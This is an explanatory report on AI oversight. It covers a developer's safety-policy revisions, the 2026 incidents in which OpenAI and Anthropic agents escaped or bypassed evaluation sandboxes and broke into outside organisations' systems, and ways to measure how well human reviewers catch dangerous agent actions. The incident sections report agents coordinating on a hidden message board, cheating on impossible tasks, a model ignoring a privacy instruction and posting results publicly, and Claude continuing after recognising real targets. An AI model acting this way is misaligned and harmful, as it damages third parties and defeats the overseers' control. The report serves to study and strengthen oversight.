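Williams and Freund were at first critical of version 3.0 but came to prefer it to the alternatives. They argue that if Anthropic had kept its promise and then used the exception, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Openly admitting the limits of its promise weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other companies. Williams and Freund also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse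 to weaken their own rules without becoming more transparent.

Competition doesn't make every safety promise hard to keep. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to board approval before it released models above a certain level. Both would put the company at much less of a disadvantage than a pause would, so it could have made those promises without waiting for its rivals.

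### Pressure from a government customer

Customers can also press a developer to remove limits. In a statement on 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the US defence department would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department said it wanted neither, but insisted on access to the model for all lawful purposes. The next day, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate Anthropic a risk to the department's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

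The dispute over weapons was partly about human oversight, since a fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Amodei argued that current AI systems were not reliable enough for this, which in effect meant it was too early to remove the person. The department argued mainly that the law, rather than a supplier, should set the limits on military operations.

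The dispute is clear evidence that a powerful customer pressed a developer to remove restrictions, and that the developer resisted despite serious consequences. Although version 3.0 took effect in the same week, the dispute isn't evidence that the department caused its changes. Anthropic didn't mention the dispute in its stated reasons, and the two restrictions covered what customers could do with its models, not when Anthropic had to pause development. The company did complain that the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

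### Whether companies follow their own rules

A developer may not fully follow its published rules. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had changed some tests without updating the policy, though the policy was ambiguous about whether an update was required. Some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step. Tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required.

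Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, then lengthened the testing interval and dropped the fixed safety margin, which made the rules easier to meet. There were good arguments for both changes, but anyone who looked only at later compliance could mistake an easier rule for better behaviour. The missing techniques were potentially more serious, because if a test makes a model look less capable than it is, the company may decide in good faith that it doesn't need stronger safeguards.

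Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedures rather than results. A company could publish every report on time and still have staff who approve risky work without examining it.

It is even harder to know what a company would have done without a rival. Anthropic's thresholds would have been just as ambiguous and the strongest security standard just as hard to meet, but the company could have waited longer for a solution. Competition is therefore a plausible cause of the change, and Anthropic itself names it, but there are other possible causes, such as the revenue the company would have lost by pausing.

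A developer can also be more cautious than its rules require. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work later in 2026, even though they had strong competitors. Since version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic has stated explicitly that it may pause when the policy doesn't require it to. To find out how much rivals affect such decisions, an investigator would need to see rejected drafts, board minutes and staff messages from the time. Similar internal records exposed Boeing's choices on the 737 MAX.

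## Agent incidents of 2026 and the testimony of staff

After their agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some internal records of what their monitors detected, who saw the warnings and what those people decided.

The Hugging Face and Claude cases both began with cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer measures how well a model can attack computers. The ordinary safeguards would interfere with the test, so the developer switches them off and relies on a sandbox to keep the agent away from real targets. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, while Anthropic's sandbox had an open internet connection that nobody knew about. In the third case, an OpenAI agent entered a government health portal while looking for answers during an evaluation.

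| Case | Agents gained access | Developer found out | Developer told the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September |
| Claude models and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though one was hard to reach |

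### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while attempting a difficult set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant its sandboxes to keep these agents off the internet and apart from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack.

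OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. The responders took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

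OpenAI restarted the evaluations two days after finding a serious compromise, the decision in this case that most resembles premature relaxation. Its staff had closed particular holes but hadn't explained why agents kept looking for new ones. The company already had some of the relevant evidence, since one team had seen the message board in May and the responders had seen it again in June. But OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the response in July didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered.

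The same thing happened at NASA, where a known problem looked less serious to senior reviewers than it was. The OpenAI episode probably wasn't normalisation of deviance, though, because it lasted about two months and nobody has shown that staff gradually lowered their standards. The June alert was also ambiguous, because an agent in a hacking test is meant to do things that would look alarming anywhere else.

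OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, the early signs "could have" led to an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the technical report's wording.

### The monitors that weren't running

OpenAI had automated monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, because it considered that work the riskiest. It didn't run them on these evaluations. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, they flagged the activity early enough to have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

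This result probably overstates how good the monitors are, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make them better at spotting this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June people received one and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas before the Challenger launch it fell on the engineers who objected.

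OpenAI names several causes of the incident. Training had rewarded some agents for cheating, and the software containing them had unknown flaws. Safeguards for customers didn't extend to internal tests, and staff were slow to escalate warnings. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues likewise found that an impossible task led agents to search widely for ways to cheat.

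The outside investigation covers the people involved in much less detail. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. There were so many records that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

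OpenAI doesn't name haste or competition as a cause, and Wijk and colleagues didn't examine the decisions that either might have influenced. No published evidence shows that somebody restarted the evaluations because a research team was waiting for the results, though this is possible. More may come out, since Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

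### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

The Medicare case was a failure of both monitoring and disclosure. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The company learned of this in August, while reviewing older incidents after the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). It disclosed the access on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by emailing a publicly available address. OpenAI said the agent hadn't seen personal health records.

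Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. He also said it was "not super-sophisticated", so it is hard to blame the failure to notice it on an unusually clever agent.

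Kwon said the delay after August happened because OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts first and because its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Neither reason involves haste or competition. No published evidence shows that OpenAI wanted to put off bad news, though a company has an obvious interest in doing so. The government may have caused some of the later delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays and worries in Canberra.

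These explanations cover the time after OpenAI found out, but not the weeks before. The most useful evidence about those weeks is what the company changed. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in an unintended way. He said this had let the company warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. The improvement from 84 days to two is encouraging, but it is based on only two cases, and the company was under intense scrutiny by the second.

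Even the Hugging Face break-in seemingly wouldn't count as an incident that OpenAI had to report under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois, according to Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

### Claude on the open internet

In Anthropic's evaluations, Claude had to break into the computers of made-up companies and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that supplied the environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude entered the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, it reached a database with several hundred rows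 of live data.

Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards, which it says would have blocked this behaviour, so the isolated environment was the main protection left. The company concedes that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs in real time, and read the transcripts more thoroughly. The first of these would have taken little effort, since somebody could have tried to open a website from the test machine.

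Reading a few transcripts afterwards would have been much less likely to help. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found the problem in six, about one in 23,500. A person who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Anthropic found all three incidents within two days once it searched for signs of internet access, but it began that search only after OpenAI's disclosure. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

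A wider search then found an older case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed other organisations' systems in January, and that Anthropic didn't discover this until August. The company had run tests for months with a fault it could have found in its own records.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that Claude had mostly done what the test asked while believing the targets were fictional. Much of this is right, but Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and this didn't lead it to stop. An unreleased model did stop once it realised. Anthropic warns against reading much into this difference, since the incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

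Other evidence suggests the operational explanation is incomplete. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so misconfiguration was not the cause. In its later assessment of its own four cases, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A properly sealed sandbox would solve the problem if only the network settings were at fault, but if the model was also too willing to overstep, the sandbox would prevent the damage without removing that tendency.

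Anthropic doesn't mention haste or competition in its July account either. The fault arose at the boundary between two companies' responsibilities. Each may have assumed that the other had checked, a mistake that could happen even at a company with no rivals.

### Why the known cases say little about frequency

All of these discoveries began with Hugging Face, which noticed the break-in on its own. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach during its own review. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It is spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age.

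The surge of reports in the second half of 2026 could therefore mean either that supervision was getting worse or that companies had started looking for incidents. Likewise, a company that reports nothing may have searched badly. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. That is much stronger evidence than a claim from a company that hadn't searched, but Anthropic's first review had missed the January case.

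The three cases show that oversight was weakest in places the companies had considered fairly safe. OpenAI had concentrated its monitors on training and internal deployment. Anthropic says that a test with only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk. The companies decided where supervision was needed before anybody had good evidence about what the newest models would do in a sandbox. They may have rushed these decisions, or made them carefully and still been wrong.

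### Work that the companies stopped

Both companies slowed down somewhat after these incidents. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying it "incurred great cost" in adding safeguards, and reports experts' estimates that the computing used to investigate the break-in alone cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI also shut down the research model behind most of the attack and locked away its weights.

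Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it first saw signs of internet access. It later became the second leading lab to reveal that it had paused some advanced training (Nolan, 2026). The training pause covered higher-risk environments and lasted several weeks. OODA Loop notes that some of these environments stayed paused until people could review them or better monitoring was ready. Reuters reported on 31 August that external testing had resumed with new safeguards.

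Anthropic apparently began its pause before OpenAI announced one, and didn't reveal it until the end of August, so neither company could count on the other slowing down. In the race models, slowing alone puts a developer at a disadvantage, so these pauses are evidence that competition doesn't always stop developers from slowing down. However, the pauses were short, and each company kept much of its research going. A developer that will stop for two weeks after a public break-in might not stop for six months because of a worrying test result.

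In another case, a model that many OpenAI staff were using, and that could work for long periods without help, ignored an instruction to keep its results private, got onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI withdrew the model, recorded its misbehaviour, improved the safeguards and restored it for internal use. Transformer reports that the company disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after celebrating the same model's work in mathematics. Withdrawing the model was cautious, but outsiders could not judge that decision at the time, or ask whether the new safeguards were good enough to bring the model back.

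Almost all of this restraint followed an incident or a failed test. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. One partial exception is Anthropic's decision in early April to move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which took priority over research where necessary. Gizmodo notes that around the same time, the company decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic didn't yet know that its models had entered anyone's systems, so it was responding to what a model could do rather than to damage.

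Reacting to incidents is much better than ignoring them, but it leaves the timing to chance. Agents in OpenAI's research systems first got unauthorised internet access on 26 May, and the company didn't stop the evaluations for good until 20 July. For most of those eight weeks, some of its staff knew that something was wrong.

### What staff can tell outsiders

Official reports rarely record whether a manager was impatient or a reviewer felt unable to object. Staff know these things, and a few have spoken publicly. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI safety researcher, confirmed that the company had improved its safeguards before restoring the long-running model. Another employee, who posts as Roon, thought it was a good sign that OpenAI had withdrawn a "well loved system" at "expense to internal acceleration".

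Roon's remark is valuable as an insider's statement that a safety decision slowed research. It supports the idea that safety work and research compete for the same hours. But Roon is also defending an employer, and readers can't check what part Roon played in the decision. The pseudonym makes checking harder, as does anonymity in press reports, where two alarming accounts may come from the same person.

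Kwon's evidence has a different weakness, since he was speaking for the company and had come to apologise. His admissions still deserve some weight, because an executive has little reason to agree falsely that his company's agent might have gone undetected. His explanation for the late notice is less convincing by itself. Any company would prefer to give that kind of explanation, and only internal messages could confirm it.

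People who leave a company can criticise it more freely. A resignation, such as Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic in September 2026, usually costs the person a salary and sometimes shares, which makes it easier to believe they are sincere. But a resignation doesn't show that supervision at the company was lax, because people can resign over the overall direction of AI development while thinking their colleagues check agents' work carefully.

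Judging a company by how many of its staff complain publicly is also risky. Suppose 100 people at one company think oversight is too weak, and one in ten says so publicly. At another, 1,000 people think so, but they hold valuable shares and fear for their jobs, so only one in 100 speaks out. Each company has ten public critics, although ten times as many people are worried at the second. Large financial stakes, such as those created by a planned public share offering, could make staff quieter just when the pressure to move fast is greatest.

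Even honest witnesses see only part of an organisation. A member of the OpenAI team that noticed the message board in May could truthfully have said that the company knew about it, while a leader of the July response could truthfully have said that nobody had told them. An investigator who interviewed only one of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion from a true account.

The most useful testimony would be about particular decisions. For example, somebody at OpenAI advised on 27 June that the evaluation could continue, and presumably gave a reason. If the reason was that a team needed its results by the end of the week, that would be direct evidence that haste had weakened oversight. If it was that agents in a hacking test always set off alarms, the cause was a mistaken judgement about risk, which slowing down the whole industry might not have prevented.

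## How to measure whether oversight is weakening

An organisation that waits for an accident will learn too late that its oversight has weakened. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that reviewers can be overloaded long before any particular failure gets past them. The approval rate is the easiest number to watch because most approval systems log it, but it is a poor measure of how well people review.

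The approval rate can even rank reviewers in the wrong order. If 1 action in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.0% of actions. A reviewer who refuses no safe actions but catches only 13.6% of dangerous ones, the catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers, approves 99.86%. A reviewer who refuses 2% of actions at random approves 98% and so looks the strictest, but stops only 1 dangerous action in 50. The approval rate can also change when the reviewing hasn't. If the agent improves until only 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the perfect reviewer's rate rises to 99.9%.

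### Seeded tests

Seeded tests measure the catch rate directly. The tester first collects items that look real but have no effect if a reviewer approves them. Some can be invented, and others can come from past near misses. The tester already knows the right answer for invented items, and for past cases *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests having people determine it by examining each case with enough time and resources.

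Careful people should agree that each test item is dangerous. If they don't, approving it isn't clearly a mistake. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and classify 125 agent actions. The "cautious" reviewer called 45 actions safe, and the "pragmatic" one called 87 safe. Real people might disagree more or less than this, but the result suggests that a tester should check for agreement before using an item.

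The tester should also include requests that look alarming but are harmless, such as deleting a folder of code that the computer can easily download again. Otherwise, a reviewer who refuses everything gets a perfect score.

The tester then inserts the items into the normal stream of requests at random times, including late in long sessions. Reviewers can know that tests take place, but not when. The system records whether the reviewer stopped each item, so the tester can compare catch rates early and late in a session, and from one month to the next.

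### The experience of airports

Airports have done this for years with threat image projection (TIP), in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added an image. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the image. Airports typically add images to 1–4% of bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that because real threats are very rare, screeners would otherwise get little feedback on how well they detect them.

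In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

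TIP scores can help identify better screeners and show changes over time, but they overstate how many real threats screeners would find. In covert tests, screeners found 79% of the items, which was below their average TIP score.

One possible reason is that some fictional items look artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on images from an airport's system. Badly aligned items were easier to find, but only about one image in six had this fault, so it raised the overall detection rate by about one percentage point.

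Excluding images of uncluttered bags made a much bigger difference, lowering the detection rate by about 10 points. A terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag, so the lower figure is more realistic. Similarly, a destructive command is probably much easier to notice on its own than in the middle of a long script. A tester who uses only obvious commands will overestimate how many dangerous actions reviewers catch in their normal work.

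Screeners may also score higher because they recognise the test images. Average TIP scores rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was the reason or screeners had become better at finding threats. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. A tester can check for recognition by keeping some items in reserve. If the catch rate rises on old items but not on new ones of similar difficulty, reviewers are probably recognising the old items.

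Screeners are more tempted to learn the test when their scores have consequences, and some airports reward or penalise them according to their TIP scores. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fictional item. They therefore recommend keeping covert tests, which also cover bag searches and pat-downs.

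Testing adds work, since screeners have to examine a bag again after finding a fictional item. It can also change the behaviour it measures. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a study of people searching for rare targets, reports that test items of this kind can improve detection. Better detection is useful, but the measured catch rate may apply only while the tests continue. If 1 request in 1,000 is really dangerous and the tester makes another 3% look dangerous, reviewers will see dangerous-looking requests about 30 times as often as they would without the tests.

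TIP also shows how performance changes during a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of checkpoint screeners whose detection rate fell after ten minutes when the workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on. The EU allows screeners to inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time.

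Even less is known about people who review AI agents. In one simulation, Turan assumes that a reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request until reliability reaches 20%. Seeded tests at random points in real sessions could replace this assumed curve with a measured one.

### How many tests are enough

If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 seeded items, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about

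1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%.

Detecting a change takes more items. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂, a tester needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

items in each period. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real.

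| Change in catch rate | Items needed in each period |
|---|---|
| From 80% to 60% | About 80 |
| From 80% to 70% | About 290 |
| From 17% to 5%, as among Anthropic's testers within a session | About 100 |

Someone who answers 200 prompts a day, 3% of them seeded, sees 80 seeded items in about 13 working days. A manager who approves three plans a day would need more than three years at the same seeding rate. Testing individuals with seeded items is therefore practical for frequent, routine approvals, but for rare, important ones the organisation would need to combine results from many people.

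If ten reviewers each see eight test items, the results can show that the team's catch rate has fallen by 20 points, but not which reviewers are responsible. Buser and colleagues found that each screener had to see about 100 images before individuals could be compared with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. In the last six months of the study, scores were so close to the maximum that this took 189 images. A reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728, more than any screener saw in that period. Organisations should therefore be cautious about disciplining someone over a dozen missed tests.

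The formulas also assume that each item provides separate information. We would learn little about other dangers from eighty showings of the same four commands. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger therefore recommended a large set of images representing the items screeners need to find.

### Other measures of review

Auditors can use logs to identify approvals that came too quickly for the reviewer to have read the work. Checking the five agents in Passi and Singh's example would have meant reading 7,230 words, which takes about 30 minutes at 240 words a minute. Someone who approved the work after two minutes would not have read most of it. A long delay doesn't prove that the reviewer read the work, because they may have been doing something else.

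If reviewers start spending less time per page, they may know the material better or have a good search tool. Planting requests with known problems among the kinds that reviewers approve fastest would show whether they still notice problems.

A second reviewer can judge the same requests without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. The share of cases where they agree is misleading, for the same reason as the approval rate. Two people who each approve 99% of requests at random will agree about 98% of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

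κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The two random reviewers would have a kappa of 0, while perfect agreement gives 1. Turan's three simulated reviewers had a kappa of 0.52. Low agreement can therefore come from different views about acceptable risk as well as from carelessness. To distinguish these causes, both reviewers can review the disputed cases again with plenty of time. A careless reviewer will often change their mind, but a real disagreement should remain.

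Second reviews can also estimate a catch rate without planted items. Suppose a team refuses 40 dangerous requests and approves 10,000 other requests. Experts with plenty of time examine a random sample of 1,000 approvals and find six that the team should have refused. This implies that the team missed about 60 dangerous requests and caught 40 out of about 100, a catch rate of 40%. Because the experts found only six, the true rate could be from about 23% to 65%, even if they missed nothing. The method uses real dangers instead of imitations, but it needs a lot of expert time when dangers are rare.

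The time between an event and its discovery measures how well the whole oversight system works, including monitors and incident teams. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose retrospective studies of oversight. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, these studies would track how many defects occurred and how long they took to find, separated by severity. Both measures can reveal a problem only after it has happened.

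Discovery delays are also easy to misread. Any incident from the past week that staff have already found must have taken a week or less to find, so recent oversight always looks fast. A search of old records makes oversight look slower, because it adds incidents with long delays, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's searches did in 2026. A company can avoid both problems by planting harmless signs of an incident in its logs and timing how long staff take to find them.

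A reviewer may approve a correct result without understanding how an agent produced it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a sample of finished tasks, why it happened, and where they could have intervened. Their accuracy and speed would show whether they can still follow the work. Complex tasks take longer to reconstruct, so comparisons over time should use tasks of similar difficulty.

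### Signs at the level of the organisation

Oversight can also fall behind even if every reviewer works as well as before. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. The gap widens if faster agents produce more work that needs review, or if a company has enough reviewers but assigns them to other work.

The following signs could indicate a growing gap. Each can also have an innocent explanation, which the company can test.

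| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Managers grant more exceptions to safety rules | The company has more projects, or a rule doesn't fit the new work | Count exceptions per project and have outsiders assess a sample |
| Testing before release takes less time | Automation finds problems faster | Run the shorter process on an older model and count how many known problems it finds |
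| A developer revises a threshold as a model approaches it | New research shows that the old threshold measured the wrong thing | Check whether that evidence came before the model's results, and publish the results under both thresholds |
| Each reviewer supervises more agents | The agents do safer work that needs fewer decisions | Count high-risk decisions per reviewer per hour and seed tests among them |
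| People read a smaller share of AI-made changes | Automated checks handle routine changes reliably | Have experts read a random sample of the unread changes and count serious defects |

Counting only new exceptions can hide growth in the total. Suppose managers grant ten exceptions a month and never cancel any. The monthly count stays flat, but after a year the company has 120 exceptions in force, a total that no one may have decided on.

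The number of agents per reviewer can rise without oversight weakening. If it rises from 5 to 20 but each agent needs a quarter as many decisions from the reviewer, the reviewer's workload hasn't changed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore suggests setting a maximum workload for each level of risk and tracking how long requests wait, how many a reviewer approves per hour, and how often reviewers overrule the system.

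The share of AI-made changes that people read is particularly hard to measure, because a recorded approval doesn't prove that anybody read the change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* counted human review comments instead, and found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer comments per line. Comments per line could fall without any loss of attention if AI tools write longer code for the same job. The paper also quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. His remark is more direct evidence than a comment count, but it describes only one person.

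Several signs together are more convincing than any one alone. Chan and colleagues say that a rise in the use of AI for high-stakes decisions, combined with more defects in AI-made research, could raise significant concerns. Either change could be harmless by itself. A company might use AI for more decisions because it has become more reliable, or find more defects because it is looking harder. Greater reliability is a less plausible explanation if defects are also rising, and the company can test whether it is just looking harder by checking whether the same amount of searching now finds more defects.

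### Setting a baseline

To show that oversight has weakened, an organisation needs to know how good it was before. It should measure this before giving agents more autonomy, because it may be unable to recreate the old arrangement later. Suppose a company stops asking reviewers to approve routine actions, then finds that they catch 60% of the problems planted to test them. Without an earlier test, it can't tell whether the change made the reviewers worse.

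The baseline should also stay fixed. Suppose the company tests 80 items a quarter, and the catch rate starts at 80% and falls by 4 percentage points each quarter. If the company compares each quarter only with the previous one, the fall will usually look like chance. After five quarters the rate is 60%, and a comparison with the baseline would probably detect the drop. NASA's engineers made a similar mistake when they compared each damaged O-ring with the worst damage they had already accepted.

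A company should record in advance which test items it will use, how it will score them, and how large a drop in the score would make it restore the old checks. If it decides after seeing the results, it can choose criteria that make the new arrangement look safe. It should also set a minimum acceptable catch rate, because a team that caught 13.6% of dangerous actions both before and after a change hasn't got worse but still provides little protection.

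Comparing people before and after a change can still mislead if something else changes at the same time, such as the model or the kind of work. The company can guard against this by keeping a randomly chosen group of teams under the old arrangement for a while. If the catch rate falls equally in both groups, the extra autonomy probably isn't the cause.

### Who should keep the score

The team that gains from faster work shouldn't run these tests, because small choices can change the result a lot, as the choice of bags did at the airport. A product team that wants to launch a more autonomous agent could produce a similar rise by choosing obvious items, without lying about any result. Its members might even believe the easier items were fairer.

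A separate safety unit would have less reason to do this, as long as the head of the product team doesn't control its budget. It would still need help from the people who do the work, since outsiders may not know what a realistic mistake looks like. A sensible compromise would be to have the product team suggest test items and the safety unit choose among them, keep its choices secret and score the results. An outside auditor could then repeat a sample of the tests, which would show whether the safety unit had become too lenient.

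### What developers and regulators publish

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about how much work their agents do than about how well people check it. Anthropic reports on productivity, Claude's role in its research, its ability to oversee and intervene in agents' actions, and the resources it uses. OpenAI reports on productivity, the pace of experiments, the use of coding agents, and how often agents succeed or need help on tasks of different lengths. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that none of these measures shows whether staff understand the work, and that neither company has said what level of any measure would lead it to limit automation.

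The intervention rate comes closest to measuring oversight, but it doesn't distinguish people who intervene because they understand the code from those who intervene only because the output looks wrong. Anthropic has also published a human catch rate from its study of paid testers. Repeating that study regularly, with its own staff as well as testers, would show whether the rate is changing.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start with the measures that are easiest to collect. These are the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and lists of what AI systems are allowed to do. Tracking attempts by AI systems to subvert research takes more effort, and retrospective studies of oversight take the most. Because some of these figures would reveal commercial secrets, Chan and colleagues propose that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps combine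 the results across the industry.

No AI regulator appears to publish catch rates or the organisational measures above. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits, but it doesn't clearly specify how much those people must understand. The EU is more precise about airport screeners, who must have extra training when their TIP score falls below a set threshold.

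## Measures to keep oversight in place, and the evidence for them

If reviewers catch less than they used to because they are tired, managers who respond by demanding more checking can make the problem worse.

### Attention as a budget

Turan compares two guards, programs that decide which of an agent's actions to refer to a person. One refers five actions a day and the other 500. By the 300th harmless request, the second guard's reviewer is probably approving out of habit, so a dangerous action may get through more easily than under the first guard. Turan therefore treats the reviewer's attention as limited and assumes that every question uses some of it.

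Turan's assumed fatigue curve from the previous section, in which reliability starts to fall after 25 requests, gives an estimate of the effect of filtering requests before review. Suppose 100 requests arrive in a day, with the dangerous ones scattered at random. Without a filter, the reviewer stops about 56% of the dangerous requests. If a filter refers only 40 requests, the reviewer stops 94% of the dangerous ones among them. That is 85% of all the dangerous requests if the filter refers 90% of them, but only 47% if it refers half, which is worse than having no filter. The filter has to refer at least 59% of the dangerous requests to be worth using.

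Turan ran a similar simulation on 125 agent actions, with a language model judging how risky each was. With a reviewer who stayed fresh for 25 requests, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the guard referred 64% of all actions. At that level, 42% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when the guard referred everything. With a reviewer who stayed fresh for 50 requests, the best share to refer was 72%. These failure rates are high partly because Turan chose mostly hard cases. As Turan acknowledges, the simulation finds that fewer referrals can be safer because it assumes reviewers tire, so a study of real reviewers is needed to confirm the result. Anthropic's paid testers did catch fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which at least supports the assumption that reviewers get worse over time.

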